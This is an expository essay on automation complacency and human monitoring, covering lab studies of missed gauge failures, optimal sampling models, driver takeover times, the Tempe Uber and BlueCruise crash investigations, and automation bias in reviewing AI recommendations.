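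### When the automation fails only once

Nobody would install an engine monitor that misses one malfunction in eight, let alone seven in sixteen. Critics could reasonably argue that we can learn little about behaviour in cockpits from how people use such a monitor. Participants might, for instance, have stopped checking the gauges because there were too many failures to deal with.

Molloy and Parasuraman answered this criticism in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed once in a 30-minute session. Participants had a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or the complex one along with other flight tasks. Only about half the people with several tasks noticed the failure. The automation had worked perfectly until then, as a real supervisor would expect, so frequent failures could not have made them give up on monitoring it. The experiment therefore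 shows that people also neglect automation that is more reliable than the program in the original study.

More people with several tasks noticed the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than when it came in the last 10. The same was true of people who had only the simple task. Nothing competed for their attention, so their decline looks more like the ordinary vigilance decrement than like complacency. People who had only the complex task noticed the failure equally well early and late.

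A demanding display may hold a person's attention only when they have nothing else to do. That would reconcile this result with Bailey's study, in which participants monitored a display while flying manually. Complexity was one of the most important influences on their performance, and they monitored worse when the monitoring was more demanding.

One failure in half an hour is still much more frequent than one in a thousand hours, so the experiment only reduces the problem of unrealistic failure rates. It also yields only one yes-or-no result per person per session. If 10 of 20 people notice the failure, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Researchers also can't separate sensitivity from caution using a single event.

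Single failures also matter because people seem to handle the first failure worst. Thackray and Touchstone's participants responded more slowly to the first failure than to the second. Prinzel cites research in which trust often dropped after a malfunction and then recovered as long as nothing else went wrong. An average over dozens of failures, like the 33% in the original experiment, consists mostly of later ones, so it may overstate how well people handle the first, which matters most in a reliable system. Training that deliberately exposes people to failures is meant to exploit the same pattern.

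### Where the attention goes

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute complacency to manual tasks that draw attention away from the automated one. This explains why the effect disappeared when monitoring the gauges was the only task, and why Thackray and Touchstone found so little of it.

The 1992 report contains some direct support for this shift. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues let a program take over one of the three tasks for 10 minutes at a time. When the program was doing one of the other tasks, people tracked the target better with the joystick and spotted malfunctions on the gauges faster. The program occasionally behaved oddly, for example by letting the target drift slowly. Asked afterwards, participants reported noticing 50% of these deviations in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and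 only 25% in fuel management. They may have noticed some of the unreported deviations and forgotten them, because they were reporting from memory.

The main experiment fits the account less well. If people with a constant program took attention away from the gauges, they should have done better at tracking or fuel management than people with an alternating program, but they did not do significantly better at either. The report used this result to argue that the alternating groups had not succeeded by neglecting the other tasks. But the result does not show where the constant groups' attention went. The measures may have been too crude to show a gain, since fuel scores varied widely between individuals in the other experiment. The participants' minds may have wandered, or they may have looked at the gauges just as often and taken in less.

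Eye tracking can distinguish between some of these possibilities. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded the eye movements of professional air traffic controllers working with and without an aid that detects conflicts between aircraft. The controllers were better at finding a conflict without the aid than when the aid failed to flag it. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than without it. This is good evidence that some supervisors look less often at the raw information when a machine is checking it for them.

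Looking away explains only some of the missed failures. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, and people with a constant program still missed failures. Duley and colleagues (1997) laid the gauges over the tracking display so that participants were looking at both at once, and participants still missed failures. These experiments contradict the assumption, used to calculate looking intervals from detection rates, that every look reveals a fault.

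The green light could cause this, because someone who glances at the window and sees "OK" may not read the four pointers underneath. That would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias, but the experiment would record it as complacency. A miss therefore doesn't necessarily show that the person neglected the whole window, since they may have attended to the wrong part of it.

People can come to depend on a second machine in a similar way. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) used simulated air traffic control to study people working with two aids, one of which did more of the job than the other. Having both could help people detect a failure of the more capable aid as long as the simpler one stayed reliable, but could make detection worse if the simpler one failed too, as the backup alarm did on the *Royal Majesty*.

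### The "folk model" objection

Sidney Dekker and colleagues doubt that complacency explains anything. In 2004, Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called it a folk model, meaning a familiar label that takes the place of an explanation. For example, an investigator finds that a crew missed a warning, concludes that the crew was complacent, and cites the missed warning as evidence. This reasoning can't be proven wrong and can be applied to almost any accident.

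The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports defined complacency as self-satisfaction based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. But incident reports rarely contain good evidence of how satisfied a pilot felt. Investigators who label a pilot complacent also tend to stop before asking why the display made the failure so hard to see.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers define the concept by measured behaviour and can separate it from related ones such as mental workload. Experiments support them. Detection does get worse under conditions that researchers can specify in advance, but the effect does not appear everywhere, as it would if it explained everything. Thackray and Touchstone looked for it and did not find it, and it disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch.

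The objection applies more strongly to the explanations of this effect. If looking at a display less often and looking at it without noticing the fault both count as inattention, then "attention moved elsewhere" fits almost any miss. To be informative, the attention account has to predict which kind of miss will happen and when. Metzger and Parasuraman's eye-movement data meet this standard better than the results from overlaid displays, where researchers inferred inattention from the miss itself.

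### Experience, confidence and trust

Professional skill does not remove the effect. Metzger and Parasuraman's professional controllers missed conflicts that they could find without automation. More experience with a particular system may even make monitoring worse. In Bailey's studies, people monitored highly reliable systems less and less well as they became more familiar with them. This makes sense if they usually checked and found nothing wrong.

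The effect is stronger in some people than in others. Prinzel divided participants by how confident they were in their own ability to monitor, although the two groups had done equally well on an earlier vigilance task. Only the less confident half monitored worse with a constant program. But when the workload rose and participants could hand the tracking task to the automation, all the confident ones kept it, while 87% of the less confident ones handed it over and then monitored better than the confident group.

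These results should be replicated before anyone uses them to select pilots. Prinzel's statistics imply that confidence accounted for about 90% of the variation in monitoring scores that other factors did not explain. Questionnaires rarely predict behaviour that well. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman had earlier found only a modest relationship between monitoring and a questionnaire measure of people's general tendency towards complacency.

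People's stated trust in automation is a less dependable guide to how well they monitor it than the word "complacency" suggests. Bailey found that people who reported more trust in the automation monitored it less well. But trust rose with reliability, and higher reliability also led to poorer monitoring, so reliability could produce much of this correlation even if trust had no effect on monitoring. Prinzel cites work by Victor Riley in which workload, skill and self-confidence, as well as trust, affected whether people used automation.

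Trust is also hard to blame because a person can be right to trust an accurate machine more than an inaccurate one and still be looking elsewhere when the accurate one fails. Bagheri and Jamieson found that people detected more failures when the experimenters explained how the automation's reliability depended on the circumstances. The explanation gave participants a reason to watch more closely at particular times, which a general warning that the machine is imperfect does not.

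## How often a supervisor should look

Metzger and Parasuraman's eye-movement data showed that some controllers looked at the radar less often when an aid was checking it for them. This doesn't prove they looked too rarely, since it may be sensible to check a dependable machine less often than a poor one. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to complacency research in 2000, and Moray developed it in 2003. They argued that a missed failure proves complacency only if the person looked less often than an ideal observer would have, because even an ideal observer misses some failures when there is too much to watch at once. Moray called people who look at the right rate "eutactic", those who look more often sceptical, and those who look less often complacent.

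The two also disliked the word "complacency" because it implies fault. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real cause may be poor design.

### The best interval between looks

To apply this objection, we need to know how often an ideal observer would look. In a simple case, this depends on three quantities: the loss c from one look, including the other work it interrupts; the average number of failures per minute, λ (lambda); and the damage d a failure does in each minute it goes unnoticed. Suppose that failures occur at random and last until the supervisor notices them, and that every look reveals any failure present.

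If she looks every T minutes, looking costs c/T per minute. A failure begins on average halfway between two looks, so it lasts T/2 minutes and does dT/2 of damage. The total cost per minute is therefore

c/T + λdT/2.

A longer interval saves looks but lets failures run for longer. The total is lowest when the saving from a slightly longer interval just equals the extra damage, which happens when c/T² = λd/2. The best interval is then

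T* = √(2c/(λd)).

The table compares two machines, with c = 1 and d = 2.

| Failures per minute (λ) | Best interval | Average delay in noticing | Cost of looking per 1,000 minutes | Damage per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 100 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 100 minutes | 50 minutes | 10 | 10 |

The second machine fails a hundredth as often as the first, so its supervisor should look a tenth as often. Each failure then lasts ten times as long, but the total loss falls by 90%. An investigator who examines the second machine's one failure in 10,000 minutes will find that nobody noticed it for perhaps 50 minutes. In the same 10,000 minutes, the first machine would have failed about 100 times and done ten times as much damage.

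Suppose a researcher counts a failure as detected only if the supervisor notices it within 10 minutes. Supervisors who follow the rule will detect every failure of the first machine but 10% of the second machine's. Ideal behaviour can therefore produce poorer detection with more reliable automation, a pattern usually taken as a sign of complacency. Similarly, achieved attention may fall as autonomy rises because users sensibly choose to monitor less, and not only because human attention is limited.

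Small departures from the ideal matter little. Looking twice as often as T*, or half as often, raises the total cost by only 25%.

### Predicting where people look

Earlier researchers had asked how people divide their looks among several instruments. John Senders began with a result from communication theory. If a signal has bandwidth W, meaning that its fastest component repeats W times a second, an observer can reconstruct the whole signal from 2W evenly spaced readings a second. An observer therefore needs to look more often at a pointer that swings more quickly.

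*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) tested this with six dials whose bandwidths ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 cycles a second. Participants practised reporting extreme readings for about ten hours before a camera filmed their eyes. Three people's recordings were fully usable. How often they looked at a dial rose almost linearly with its bandwidth, but the slope was 1.34 instead of the predicted 2.

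Across the six dials, the correlation between the predicted and measured rates was 0.999. But the slowest dial needed 0.06 looks a second and got about 0.22, nearly four times as many, while the fastest needed 0.96 and got about 0.82. The measured rates include an estimate of repeated looks at the same dial, which the camera could not separate. A model can predict almost perfectly which instruments people look at most and still be wrong about whether they look often enough. Senders and his co-authors suggested that people forget readings and so have to check even a slow dial again. They also thought that their artificial signals may have been too predictable, and that the pointers may not all have varied over the same range.

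An equipment failure in the same experiment created a situation closer to supervising automation. For one participant, the dial meant to move fastest was dead throughout the recording, which the experimenters discovered only afterwards. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and not at all in the tenth, and spread the spare looks over the other five dials. Ignoring a pointer that carries no information is an efficient use of attention, but a supervisor who has stopped looking at a steady gauge will not find out if it is steady because it is stuck.

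Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual sampling processes revisited*, repeated Senders's work with modern eye trackers and again found a nearly linear relationship. They also recorded the pointers' positions at each moment. Senders had not, so he could not check whether a person's next look depended on the last reading.

In theory, a supervisor should look again sooner after a reading near the limit, because the pointer may cross it soon. The 1966 report includes a formula for how long an observer can wait after each reading. Suppose a pointer wanders around its average, the limit is one standard deviation above that average, and the correlation between readings falls by 63% for each minute between them. An observer who accepts a 2.3% chance that the pointer is over the limit at the next look can wait about 9 seconds after an average reading, but only about 2 seconds after a reading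 halfway to the limit. The formula suits faults that develop gradually. If faults occur at random and without warning, the interval T* is the same after every look that finds nothing wrong, because those looks don't help predict the next fault.

Other models account for the value of the information. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) considers a supervisor who resets the controls after each look. Before looking, the supervisor estimates how much a new reading would improve decisions on average, given what is already known, and chooses the waiting time with the highest expected payoff.

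The psychologist Christopher Wickens combined such considerations with the physical pull of a display in a model called SEEV. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how strongly something catches the eye, and effort is the work of moving the eyes or head to it. Expectancy is how often new information appears there, much like Senders's bandwidth, and value is the importance of the task it serves. In one common version, the attention an area attracts is

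salience − effort + expectancy × value,

with a weight on each term. An ideal observer would be guided mainly by expectancy and value, and would count effort only as part of the cost of looking. Salience can pull people away from this ideal, because the brightest thing on a panel need not be the most important.

Horrey, Wickens and Consalus reported in 2006 that SEEV accounted for about 95% of the variation in drivers' scanning in two simulator experiments. But Senders's results show that a close fit does not prove drivers looked often enough. These models also mostly describe where the eyes point, although people can pick up some information from the edge of their vision.

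*Expectancy or Salience?* (2023) repeated the dial experiment to separate two of SEEV's terms, and found that salience and bandwidth both drew people's attention. It recommends making critical elements of a display salient. Silent failures are hard to notice partly because they aren't salient. In a reliable system expectancy is also low, so only the value of catching the failure draws the supervisor's eyes back to the display.

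### People compared with an optimum

Few studies have compared people's sampling with a calculated optimum, and not all of them show people looking too little. Sheridan and Rouse had people predict a randomly varying signal at their own pace and choose how far ahead to predict. Participants tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when these were optimal, which looks more like scepticism than complacency. Sheridan and Rouse also estimated which task settings would have made each person's choices nearly optimal, a useful precaution because someone who seems irrational may only be assuming different penalties. However, predicting a signal is quite different from supervising a machine that almost always works.

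Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) applied the idea to complacency in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and compared it with data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they improved over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency. This is good evidence against a habit of neglect that grows with experience, but it doesn't show that these people were looking often enough.

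Their model also implied that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This seems to contradict the formula for T*, but a time limit on each failure can explain it. With the 10-second limit of the 1992 gauge experiment, a person who looks every T seconds, where T is at least 10, catches 10/T of the failures. Suppose that each miss carries a fixed penalty D and each look costs c. With λ now measured per second, the cost per second is

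c/T + λD(1 − 10/T) = λD + (c − 10λD)/T.

If 10λD is greater than c, shorter intervals between looks are better, down to 10 seconds. If it is less than c, the supervisor should never look. The program that missed two malfunctions in 10 minutes is worth watching only if a miss is more than 30 times as bad as a look. For the program that missed seven, the threshold is about 9. When a miss is more than 30 times as bad as a look, the ideal supervisor checks both programs every 10 seconds. When it is between 9 and 30 times as bad, she watches only the worse program.

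Even without knowing how much effort a look takes or how much harm a missed failure does, we can use the same experiment to test whether people looked at the ideal rate. If both are the same for everyone, an ideal supervisor would watch the constant 56.25% program at least as often as the alternating one, which left fewer failures to find. But people with the constant program caught a much smaller share of the failures. Unless the two groups looked equally often and differed only in how much they noticed, at least one group was not looking at the ideal rate.

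One could defend Moray and Inagaki's objection by noting that participants did not know the failure rates, and that a changeable program gives people more reason to look because each look also shows them how it is behaving now. The groups were also small. Even so, this comparison weakens the objection where it concerns the effect of consistency. The objection remains strong against studies that show only that people miss more failures when automation is more reliable.

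### What the standard leaves out

A real supervisor seldom knows λ. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be supervising either machine in the first table. If she has to choose a single interval, she should use the average of the two failure rates, which gives about 14 minutes. This is much closer to 10 minutes than to 100 because neglecting a bad machine does much more harm than checking a good one too often.

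A short run of successes is weak evidence that λ is low. A single walk along a railway, for example, is almost as likely to be uneventful on a dangerous line as on a safe one. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss on a British railway involving a team that had already walked back from a job once while trains were running. Because nothing had happened, they assumed it would be safe to do so again after lunch.

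Failure rates also change. Suppose a machine fails at the higher rate in the table for 10% of the time and at the lower rate for the rest. A supervisor who knows which period she is in can adjust how often she looks, and her total cost is about 40% lower than with the best fixed interval. That may help explain why people detect more failures when they understand how a machine's reliability depends on circumstances.

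The supervisor also may not bear the damage herself. If she bears only 1% of it, her own best interval between looks at the less reliable machine is 100 minutes instead of 10, and the total cost to everyone is five times as high. She would then be complacent judged by the total cost, even though she is eutactic judged by the costs she bears.

The formula also assumes that looks take no time. Senders and colleagues treated attention as a single channel and the instruments as a queue. If two instruments need attention at once, one has to wait, and a brief event on it may go unseen. A supervisor with several tasks can therefore miss failures even if she never wastes a look.

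Finally, people can look at a display and miss a failure, as they did when the gauges were superimposed on the tracking task. If each look has an independent 50% chance of revealing a failure, the best interval between looks at the less reliable machine shortens from 10 minutes to about 6, but the average delay in noticing a failure still rises from 5 minutes to nearly 9.

If half of all failures look normal however often the supervisor checks the display, each look is less useful, and the best interval between looks lengthens to about 14 minutes. To find the failures that look normal, she needs another source of information, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* needed the Loran-C.

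## Taking back control of a partly automated car

How often a supervisor needs to look depends partly on how long a failure can last before it does harm. For a car on a motorway, that may be only a few seconds. It also depends on how much of the driving the car has taken on. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels:

- Level 0: the driver drives, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
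- Level 1: the car controls either its steering or its speed.
- Level 2: the car controls both, but the driver must watch the road all the time.
- Level 3: the car does all the driving in certain conditions. The driver may do something else but must take over when the car asks.
- Level 4: the car drives itself within a limited area or in limited conditions and does not need a driver to take over there.
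- Level 5: the car drives itself everywhere.

The driver's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver has to notice silent failures, while a Level 3 driver mainly has to answer takeover requests. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* (2026), Level 2 is the highest level available to US consumers, except for a Mercedes system authorised on certain roads in California and Nevada. Most American drivers of partly automated cars therefore have to notice silent failures, which is the harder job, but most takeover experiments have studied how drivers answer takeover requests.

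### From the request to the steering wheel

Suppose a driver is reading on her phone when her Level 3 car can no longer detect the lane markings and sounds an alarm. She has to notice the alarm, look up, work out what is happening and decide whether to brake or steer. She also has to put down the phone and get her hands and feet back to the controls. Researchers can time some of these steps separately, such as how long she takes to look at the road. The most common measure is takeover time, which runs from the takeover request (here, the alarm) until she brakes, steers or presses a button. If there is no request, it runs from the start of the event that requires her to act.

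*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, and the mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds. A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 85 metres in that time. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

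The table shows how much the average changed in experiments that varied one condition and held the others constant.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic, compared with none | +0.49 seconds |
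| Visual task with hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 seconds |

The results for closed eyes, traffic and the type of signal are each based on five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even though reactions generally slow as people get older.

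Drivers took over in an average of 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Those with more time probably took longer because they could, perhaps checking their mirrors or adjusting their position first. A slow takeover is therefore poor evidence of low attention unless the driver had to hurry.

Takeover time also includes delays that have little to do with attention, such as the time a driver who is already watching the road needs to free her hands from a phone. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers needed more time to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and understand the request to take over. This helps explain why holding a device slowed people much more than looking at one with their hands free.

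The averages probably make drivers look faster than they would be on the road. Most of the studies tested the same people in several conditions, and people respond about a second faster the second time, so the averages are probably too short for a driver whose car has never asked for help before. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, because they had no takeover time. But only five of the studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may feel less need to hurry because they know they can't get hurt.

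Crashes also depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average driver. Suppose drivers have eight seconds to respond and take 2.7 seconds on average. If their response times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 0.07% of drivers will respond too late when the standard deviation is one second, and about 2.4% when it is two seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied more in conditions where the average was slower, but they warned that their results could not establish a safe amount of time.

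The quality of a driver's response matters as well as its speed. Some of the studies found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

### When the car does not ask

de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999), in *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the automated highway system*, used a simulator to test what drivers do when automation fails and leaves it to them to step in. Twenty people took test rides in a car that drove itself as part of a platoon, a line of cars travelling close together. The car either led the platoon or followed one second or a quarter of a second behind the car in front. In the emergency, drivers had to take over the speed control to avoid ending up 10 centimetres from the car ahead. Only half of them did.

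With so few participants, the true share is very uncertain, and it is unclear how many of the others failed to notice the problem. At 100 kilometres per hour, a quarter of a second is only about 7 metres, so drivers who had got used to following that closely might have seen the gap shrink and trusted the car to deal with it. De Waard and colleagues interpreted the result as support for the idea that people using such systems are susceptible to complacency. Participants had lower physiological arousal and reported less mental effort during automated driving, which suggests that they were less engaged. But these findings don't show whether the drivers who did nothing had missed the failure or misjudged it.

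In the table, a takeover request saves about half a second, but that figure covers only drivers who responded. The experiment shows that the main benefit of a request may be that more people respond at all.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the system to reach Level 4, but it was still under development, so a human operator had to watch the road and intervene like a Level 2 driver. Uber instructed operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses footage from a camera facing the operator, her phone records and the car's data to reconstruct what she was doing.

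The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent nearly 11 minutes (34% of the time) looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit the pedestrian. In roughly the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

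The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The operator had just looked down, and she kept her eyes down for five seconds. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no interaction at that time.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Ten seconds after that, she switched it back on. A researcher who had recorded only that response would have concluded that she was ready to take over, when in fact she was ready only if the car alerted her. This is one driver on one evening, but it illustrates how far responses to requests can overstate attention to failures that trigger no alert.

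The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on the pedestrian was where a driver would normally look. To stop in time, the operator would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, slightly less than the 2.25-second average for urgent takeovers. But many of the drivers included in that average were doing another task with their hands off the wheel, while an operator following Uber's instructions would have been ready to act. Braking slightly too late to stop would still have made the impact less severe.

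This window is so short that an operator who looked down for just two seconds as the car left the curve could no longer have stopped before reaching the pedestrian.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the system. The agency called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". As with the *Royal Majesty*, an accident alone can't establish that explanation, but it is plausible because few people would watch television for a third of the time while steering a car themselves. Fatigue from monitoring is a poor explanation because she was already looking towards something in the console before the car reached a public road, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor.

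Uber had made the car heavily dependent on the operator's attention. Its software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying the pedestrian and discarded the record of her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict her path. When it detected an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm and to give the operator time to act. It was also designed not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe.

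Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving, because their radar might have interfered with Uber's system. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Those simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in an independent test on a closed track, the system also either avoided a dummy or slowed the car significantly.

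About five months earlier, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one, so one person had to watch the road and record events on the tablet. Uber's cameras could have revealed the problem, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode without a reprimand. The NTSB named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and insufficient state oversight of testing.

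### Out of the loop

Looking away explains what happened in Tempe, but a driver who watches the road the whole time can still be unprepared to take over. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using an expert system (a program that gives specialist advice) to automate a navigation task. When the program failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept while working with the program.

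Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone making decisions has to work out what each piece of information means, while someone watching a machine decide can see the same information without interpreting it. For example, a driver about to change lanes on a motorway checks whether the van behind is gaining on her. A driver supervising an automated lane change may see the same van without judging its speed. If the car hands back control halfway through, she has to make that judgment from scratch.

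An alarm can fix the problem of looking away by getting the driver to look up. It does much less for a driver who is out of the loop, since she may already be looking at everything she needs to see. Takeover time may not distinguish the two problems, because a driver who is out of the loop could grab the wheel immediately and still steer into a van.

We can't infer from the navigation experiment how large this effect is in cars, because choosing a route is slower and more deliberate than avoiding a collision. Researchers also sometimes use "in the loop" to mean that the driver is following what happens on the road, and sometimes to mean that she is physically steering and braking. A Level 2 driver with her hands off the wheel is out of the loop in the physical sense even if she is watching the road closely, so experiments that do not distinguish the two senses may be measuring different problems.

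### Drivers on public roads

At a hearing on 31 March 2026, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that drivers using automated systems were much more likely than other drivers to focus on phones or the car's screens. She described the systems as mainly convenience features that do not improve safety (WDBO, *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, 2026).

Even if her comparison is right, automation might not be the whole cause. People who like using their phones in the car may use automation more, and drivers may turn it on mostly on easy roads, where they would feel free to look away even when driving manually. A good test would record the same drivers over several weeks, on similar roads, with the system on and off. It would also show whether their attention declines as they gain experience. Researchers should also keep the signs of inattention separate. A long look at a screen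 can make drivers miss a hazard, while taking their hands off the wheel mainly delays their response to one they have seen. In cars that allow hands-free driving, having hands off the wheel isn't a sign of misuse.

The hearing concerned two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. In both, a Ford travelling at more than 70 miles per hour at night hit stationary vehicles, and neither the driver nor the car did anything to avoid them. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports that the monitoring systems meant to detect distracted drivers had missed glances away from the road.

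In the San Antonio crash, the driver was looking at the navigation system. According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, he had received two alerts to watch the road in the 30 seconds before the crash. These alerts were not takeover requests, because they warned him only that he was looking away, not that he was about to have to take control. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was drunk and using her phone. Inattention was only part of that case, and it is hard to say how much of it to attribute to automation.

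Ford noted that the investigation found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because a system can work as designed and still fail to detect a stopped car. The board's vice chair, Michael Graham, said that some systems have trouble detecting stationary vehicles, but that carmakers explain this only in the owner's manual. Drivers who do not read the manual have no particular reason to watch more closely for stopped cars.

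The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It does not decide who is legally at fault, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil claims for damages. The Philadelphia driver faced a separate charge of homicide while driving under the influence, and in March 2026 the case had no trial date.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has focused on whether Tesla's cars warn drivers in time. It began investigating the company's Full Self-Driving feature, a Level 2 system, in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. In spring 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. This step can lead to a recall but is not a finding that the cars are defective.

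*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that a federal agency found evidence that Tesla's FSD can fail to detect fog, glare or dust and to warn drivers about them in time. A driver who is warned too late is in much the same position as one who gets no warning. An earlier warning might have prevented a resulting crash, even though it would be reasonable to blame the driver's inattention at Level 2, where the rules require constant watching.

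### What crash records can show

Crash investigations can establish in detail how a failure happened, as the Tempe report did, but they are much less useful for deciding whether partial automation makes driving safer overall.

Even a simple count of crashes "involving automation" can mislead. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving feature was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that NTSB investigators found the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode in roughly the 18 months before the Tempe crash, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

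Other crashes may be missing from the records. US regulations do not require partly automated systems to record data during a crash, so manufacturers often cannot report properly on crashes involving these systems. NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance technology in the past decade, but these cases are not a random sample, and the total does not account for how many miles people drove without crashing.

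Comparing crash rates per mile solves only part of this problem, because people use automation more on some roads than on others. Suppose manual drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and three in cities, and drive equally far on each, so their overall rate is two. If people use automation only on motorways and have 1.2 crashes per million miles with it, automation appears to reduce the crash rate by 40% compared with all manual driving, but it increases the rate by 20% compared with manual driving on motorways.

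Partial automation can make driving safer even if drivers pay less attention, because the car also avoids hazards that a human driver would have missed. Suppose a person driving by hand fails to avoid one hazard in 1,000. An automated car handles 99% of hazards itself and leaves the rest to its driver. If she catches 95% of those, the two together fail once in 2,000 hazards, which is twice as safe as manual driving. If she catches only half, they fail once in 200, which is five times as dangerous. In this example, partial automation is safer than manual driving only if she catches more than 90% of what the car misses. Researchers cannot calculate that percentage from crash records, because the records usually leave out the failures that drivers caught in time.

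## Reviewing the recommendations of an AI system

A recruiter, doctor or fact-checker who reviews an AI system's recommendations one at a time can usually take as long as she likes over each case. She doesn't miss errors because she was looking elsewhere, as a driver who looks down at the wrong moment can miss a hazard for good. On paper, the system has no autonomy, because a person decides every case.

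A person reviewing an AI system's recommendations has to enter a decision on each one, and the easiest decision is to approve what the AI proposed. An inattentive reviewer approves without checking, and her approval looks the same as one given after a careful check. If she approves every recommendation without reading it, the AI is in effect making the decisions.

Software can also remove the advantage of seeing each case separately. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment with students who used AI writing suggestions, notes that most commercial writing tools let people accept all suggestions at once by default. In the experiment, some students had to accept or reject each of eight suggestions, and others also had to give a written reason. Requiring separate decisions makes students respond to every suggestion, but they may still not read each one.

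Reviewing an AI system's recommendations is easier to study than driving because researchers can plant errors among the recommendations and count how many each person accepts.

### An aid that was sometimes wrong

That measure originated in a flight simulator experiment. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students steered with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map, and watched a set of gauges. Half had the computer aid, which failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

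Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same events. These were errors of omission, like the missed gauge failures in the complacency experiments. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Researchers who study AI recommendations now count similar errors.

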